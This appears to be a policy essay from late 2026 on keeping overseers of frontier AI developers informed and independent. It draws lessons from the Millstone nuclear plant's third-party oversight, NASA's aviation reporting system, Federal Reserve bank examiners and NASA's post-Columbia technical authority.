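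State legislators have opposed federal limits on their powers. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). An AI safety bill from one signatory, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, would have given whistleblowers a right to sue, but it had failed in the state senate after the White House opposed it. Broadband Breakfast also reports that a summary from Trahan, dated 19 November, describes a change that would let more protective state laws stand. If that change reached the final text, Illinois could probably keep its audits.

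The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November but hadn't passed, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. Wiener will join the new House of Representatives that day. His AI agenda includes whistleblower protection and independently verified safety standards. He may have to decide whether a federal law should replace the one he wrote for California.

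## Which arrangements have kept overseers both informed and independent?

In October 1996, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told a power company it couldn't restart its reactors until it had a plan to protect employees who raised safety concerns and an independent organisation to oversee that plan. No authority had that kind of power over a frontier developer in early December 2026. Aviation, banking and spaceflight have tried other ways to keep overseers informed, and a developer could copy some of them without waiting for a law.

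### The Millstone nuclear plant

Millstone, in Connecticut, had three reactors and belonged to Northeast Utilities, which employed George Galatis. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) cites a company study from that January, which found that managers tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns. Company studies had found similar problems since 1991, but managers hadn't acted on them effectively. Employees were taking an average of 42 allegations a year to the NRC, which suggested that the company's own channels didn't work.

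All three reactors were already out of service. The company had shut one down for refuelling in November 1995 and the other two in early 1996 because of equipment problems. That June, the NRC decided that none could restart without its commissioners' approval, according to Callan (1998), in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*, a report by the head of the NRC's staff. The October order then set terms for the outside overseer:

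- The company would propose and hire it, but the NRC had to approve it.
- None of its members could have worked on the activities they would oversee.
- Its staff could go anywhere on the site once they had passed the NRC's access checks.
- It had to report to the NRC and the company at the same time, at least every quarter.
- The company had to respond to each of its recommendations.
- The oversight would continue until the NRC was satisfied.

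The order also covered employees who brought the overseer a safety concern. The overseer had to encourage them to tell the company or, failing that, the NRC. If they refused to do either, the overseer passed the concern to the NRC and limited who learned their identity. OpenAI's assessors, by contrast, have to involve the company when an employee approaches them.

The company chose Little Harbor Consultants. NRC staff interviewed each member of its team and made both firms certify under oath that Little Harbor was financially independent. The consultants interviewed 239 workers in the summer of 1997 and 298 in February 1998, and made about 111 recommendations. By April 1998 the company had responded to all but four, though the consultants thought 40 of the responses needed further evaluation.

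Employees reported more concerns to the company, which received 96 in 1996 and 199 in 1997. The company substantiated about 55% of them in both years, a share that should have fallen if the new programme had mainly attracted baseless complaints. This evidence is limited because the company judged its own cases and had increased the programme's staff from three or four to about 25. Allegations to the NRC barely changed, rising from 71 to 74, the highest 1997 total for any American nuclear plant. They fell substantially in the second half of 1998, after the NRC had allowed one reactor to restart, according to Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*.

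The threat of staying shut probably accounted for much of the improvement. The NRC also imposed a $2.1 million fine, then a record, but repairs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted the owner, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017). The company also replaced key managers during the shutdown, so nobody can say how much Little Harbor achieved by itself.

Its presence didn't prevent new problems. In the summer of 1997, the company took action against two contractors and later reversed it as inappropriate. Separate disciplinary action in the training department led to allegations of discrimination. The company then set up a board of managers to review every proposed reprimand, demotion or dismissal for signs of retaliation.

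The safeguards on Little Harbor's independence also weakened at the end. Its contract barred it from working for Northeast Utilities for 12 months after the oversight ended, so that it wouldn't write flattering reports in the hope of more business. Northeast Utilities asked to drop this condition so that it could keep using Little Harbor for periodic assessments. NRC staff didn't object, because they thought the consultants had been suitably critical and local people trusted them. Those were good reasons to trust Little Harbor, but the next overseer might expect the same exception. One commissioner voted to end the oversight partly because the company planned further independent audits, according to comments the NRC (1999) published.

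In 1996 a State of Connecticut council criticised both the company that ran Millstone and the NRC for responding poorly to employees' concerns. In April 1999, after its inspector general had questioned how staff handled the dismissals, the NRC (1999) found that the company had discriminated against three employees in 1993 and 1995, but didn't find enough evidence of discrimination in three dismissals from 1996. It imposed no fine because the company had since improved. Months later the NRC (2000) withdrew one of its four reprimands after a manager supplied new information showing that he wasn't responsible. The process took years, but a faster one might have punished the wrong person.

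Millstone still had an employee concerns programme in 2021, and staff could also go directly to the NRC, according to The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021). The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026) lists only one to three allegations a year about the plant since 2022. A low count is ambiguous, but a sudden rise is easier to interpret. Allegations about the St. Lucie plant in Florida rose from 4 in 2023 to 21 in 2024, and the NRC confirmed that operations staff there were afraid to raise concerns, according to its *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report*.

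### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its pilots misunderstood their clearance to descend. A United Airlines crew had nearly done the same six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The FAA wanted people in aviation to share reports of such near misses. Earlier reporting schemes had failed, so it asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to collect the reports, according to Martin of the flight-training site Boldmethod. The Aviation Safety Reporting System started in April 1976.

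Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). NASA removes names, companies and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA promises not to use the reports for discipline (NASA, 2021), but the system does not cover accidents or crimes.

Pilots who report a mistake also get some protection if the FAA learns of it another way. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the violation was unintentional and the pilot meets certain other conditions. CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* lists two: the pilot must have reported the incident within 10 days and must not have had another violation in the previous five years.

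This system also protects people who report their own mistakes, whereas whistleblower laws mostly protect those who report somebody else's wrongdoing. At an AI developer, that might be an engineer who forgot to turn on monitoring before starting an agent. The engineer may be the only person who knows, and without that protection would have a strong reason to say nothing.

It's hard to say how many accidents the system has prevented, because flying has become safer for many reasons. The reports also can't be used to measure how common a mistake is, since people choose what to send in. Pilots often report to qualify for the waiver, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the American pilots' association AOPA. The waiver brings in reports that NASA might not otherwise get, but it skews them towards mistakes that could lead to a penalty.

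NASA also can't order anyone to fix what pilots report. In November 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, an airline captain used the system to complain that the aircraft's manual was badly inadequate, but the MAX kept flying until the second crash.

Confidentiality would be harder to protect at an AI developer than in aviation. Removing a pilot's name hides one person among many thousands, but if only five people ran a safety test, their managers could probably guess who had filed a report about it.

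### Examiners inside banks

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assigns teams of examiners to the largest banks, and many examiners have worked from offices inside those banks. They resemble the evaluators now embedded at Anthropic, except that a bank can't end its examiners' access. If fear of losing access were the only reason overseers go easy on a company, bank examiners should have been tough.

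In 2009, after the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine its supervision of banks, on the understanding that his findings would stay secret. He interviewed dozens of its employees. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), the biggest obstacle he found was its own culture, which had become too deferential to the banks. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, who often pushed for a consensus that watered down the findings. Beim advised the New York Fed to hire expert examiners who weren't afraid to speak up.

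Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 and examined the investment bank Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months, and in 2014 the news organisation ProPublica published excerpts from about 46 hours of meetings she had secretly recorded. In one meeting, her colleagues discussed a Goldman deal that their senior supervisor considered legal but shady. One colleague worried that criticism might discourage Goldman from telling them about such deals in future. METR similarly worried about discouraging developers when it drafted its report on the Hugging Face attack.

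Segarra said her superiors pressed her to change a finding that Goldman lacked a proper conflict-of-interest policy, and fired her because she refused. The New York Fed denied this and said it fired her for poor performance. A judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whose account was true.

The recordings are good evidence of what examiners said in those meetings, but someone in a dispute with her employer chose when to record. Beim's interviews covered more people and didn't depend on her case. The two sources show that legal access doesn't stop overseers from worrying about their relationship with the company, and that an overseer's own managers can soften a finding before the company sees it. Neither source can show whether examiners based inside banks find fewer problems than visiting ones would.

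### NASA's technical authority after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. Foam had come off on earlier flights too, and managers had gradually begun to treat it as a maintenance problem.

After the Challenger disaster in 1986, investigators criticised NASA's "silent safety" system, which lacked staff, independence and authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation at NASA, but found the shuttle programme's safety culture "straining to hold together the vestiges" of a once-robust system. The managers responsible for launching on schedule could also decide which technical standards to relax. Board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by Warwick in FlightGlobal, said, "The programme should not be deciding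 its own margins."

The board therefore recommended a separate technical authority. According to Spaceflight Now, only this authority could grant exceptions to technical standards. It would decide what counted as an anomaly, which might have stopped managers from getting used to falling foam. It would also independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Its funding would come from NASA headquarters instead of the shuttle programme.

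NASA's administrator appointed Admiral Walter Cantrell to the role in August 2004. A task group that reviewed the changes thought NASA had met the intent of the board's management recommendations, according to SpaceRef. According to a more critical set of observations, also published by SpaceRef, weak leadership made the return to flight slower, costlier and more complicated than necessary.

In July 2005, the first flight after the accident again lost a large piece of foam, which missed the shuttle. Before the second flight, in 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both put on record that they opposed launching because foam might come off again. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They didn't appeal, because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if the shuttle had been damaged. The shuttle landed safely on 17 July, which NASA (2007)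 counted as the successful end of its second return-to-flight mission.

We can't tell from one safe landing who was right, but the two officials stated their objections openly and kept their jobs, and everyone knew who had accepted the risk. The case also showed that an authority inside the organisation it checks has limited power, since the administrator could still launch over its objections.

### What an AI developer could copy

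| Feature | Could a developer adopt it alone? | What needs a public authority? | Security or confidentiality cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than management appoints and removes the overseer | Partly; its board could do it | An appointment the company can't cancel | The company has less say over who sees its secrets |
| Rotation | Yes | Only making it compulsory | More people learn the secrets |
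| Written contact rules | Yes | Stopping a company from writing rules that ban useful contact | Low, though records of contacts could expose critics |
| Protected channels | Partly; it can promise not to punish its own staff | Legal protection and immunity from fines | Reports may contain trade secrets or unfixed security flaws |
| Written answers to dissent | Yes | Making the company share the answers with a regulator | Answers could leak or come out in a lawsuit |
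| Power to stop work | Yes, inside the company | A stop that binds managers and directors who disagree | The overseer needs early access to unreleased models |

**Appointment and removal.** Millstone's owner chose its consultants, Little Harbor, but couldn't remove them without the NRC's agreement. This gave them less independence than Gujarat's randomly assigned auditors, but more than an evaluator that a developer can stop inviting. A developer could partly reproduce this protection by signing a two-year contract that only its board's safety committee could end, and only with a published reason. This would be weaker than a regulator's order because the developer's directors could still change the arrangement.

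Employees on an internal panel that monitored Millstone's concerns programme served for about 16 months. Rotation like this gives people less time to grow close to those they oversee, but a new evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer works. Staggering the changes would help keep experienced people on the team. Suppose six evaluators work inside a developer and two are replaced every six months, so that each new member stays for 18 months. After each change, four of the six still have at least six months' experience. However, 16 people would learn the company's secrets within three years, compared with six people if nobody rotated. Rotation wouldn't have solved the problem Beim found, because a new examiner would have had the same bosses.

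**Contact rules and protected channels.** Pilots can check in advance what they may report, to whom and by when. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 dispute whether they had equally clear rules. A developer could write such rules within weeks and have someone review proposed discipline before it takes effect, as Millstone did. Millstone's reviewers were managers, so a developer would do better to include someone from outside the company. The reviewers could compare a proposed dismissal with how the company had treated similar violations, although this would require showing an outsider confidential personnel records.

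A public authority would have to offer immunity and set its limits, because a developer can't waive a fine that a regulator might impose. If immunity covered deliberate violations, a company could use reports to escape punishment, which is one reason the FAA's waiver excludes such violations.

**Written answers.** A duty to reply doesn't guarantee a good answer, so someone has to assess the replies, as Little Harbor did at Millstone. But a written answer is harder to forget than a conversation. At a developer, it would show who decided to release a model over an objection and what they knew at the time. For that reason, lawyers might advise managers to write as little as possible, so a useful rule would require managers to address the evidence and name the person who accepted the risk.

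OpenAI's safety committee can already halt a release, and a company could give an official like NASA's technical authority the sole right to waive a test promised in its safety framework. Neither arrangement would bind a board determined to go ahead. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he also warned that AI is advancing much faster than political institutions usually act.

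Stopping work can also be expensive even when the decision is justified, and more so when it is mistaken. The first Millstone reactor to restart had been out of service for more than two years. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so an authority that needed even a few weeks to decide could cost them a lot. The authority would face pressure to approve quickly, and to do that safely it would need people who already knew the models well when a dispute began.
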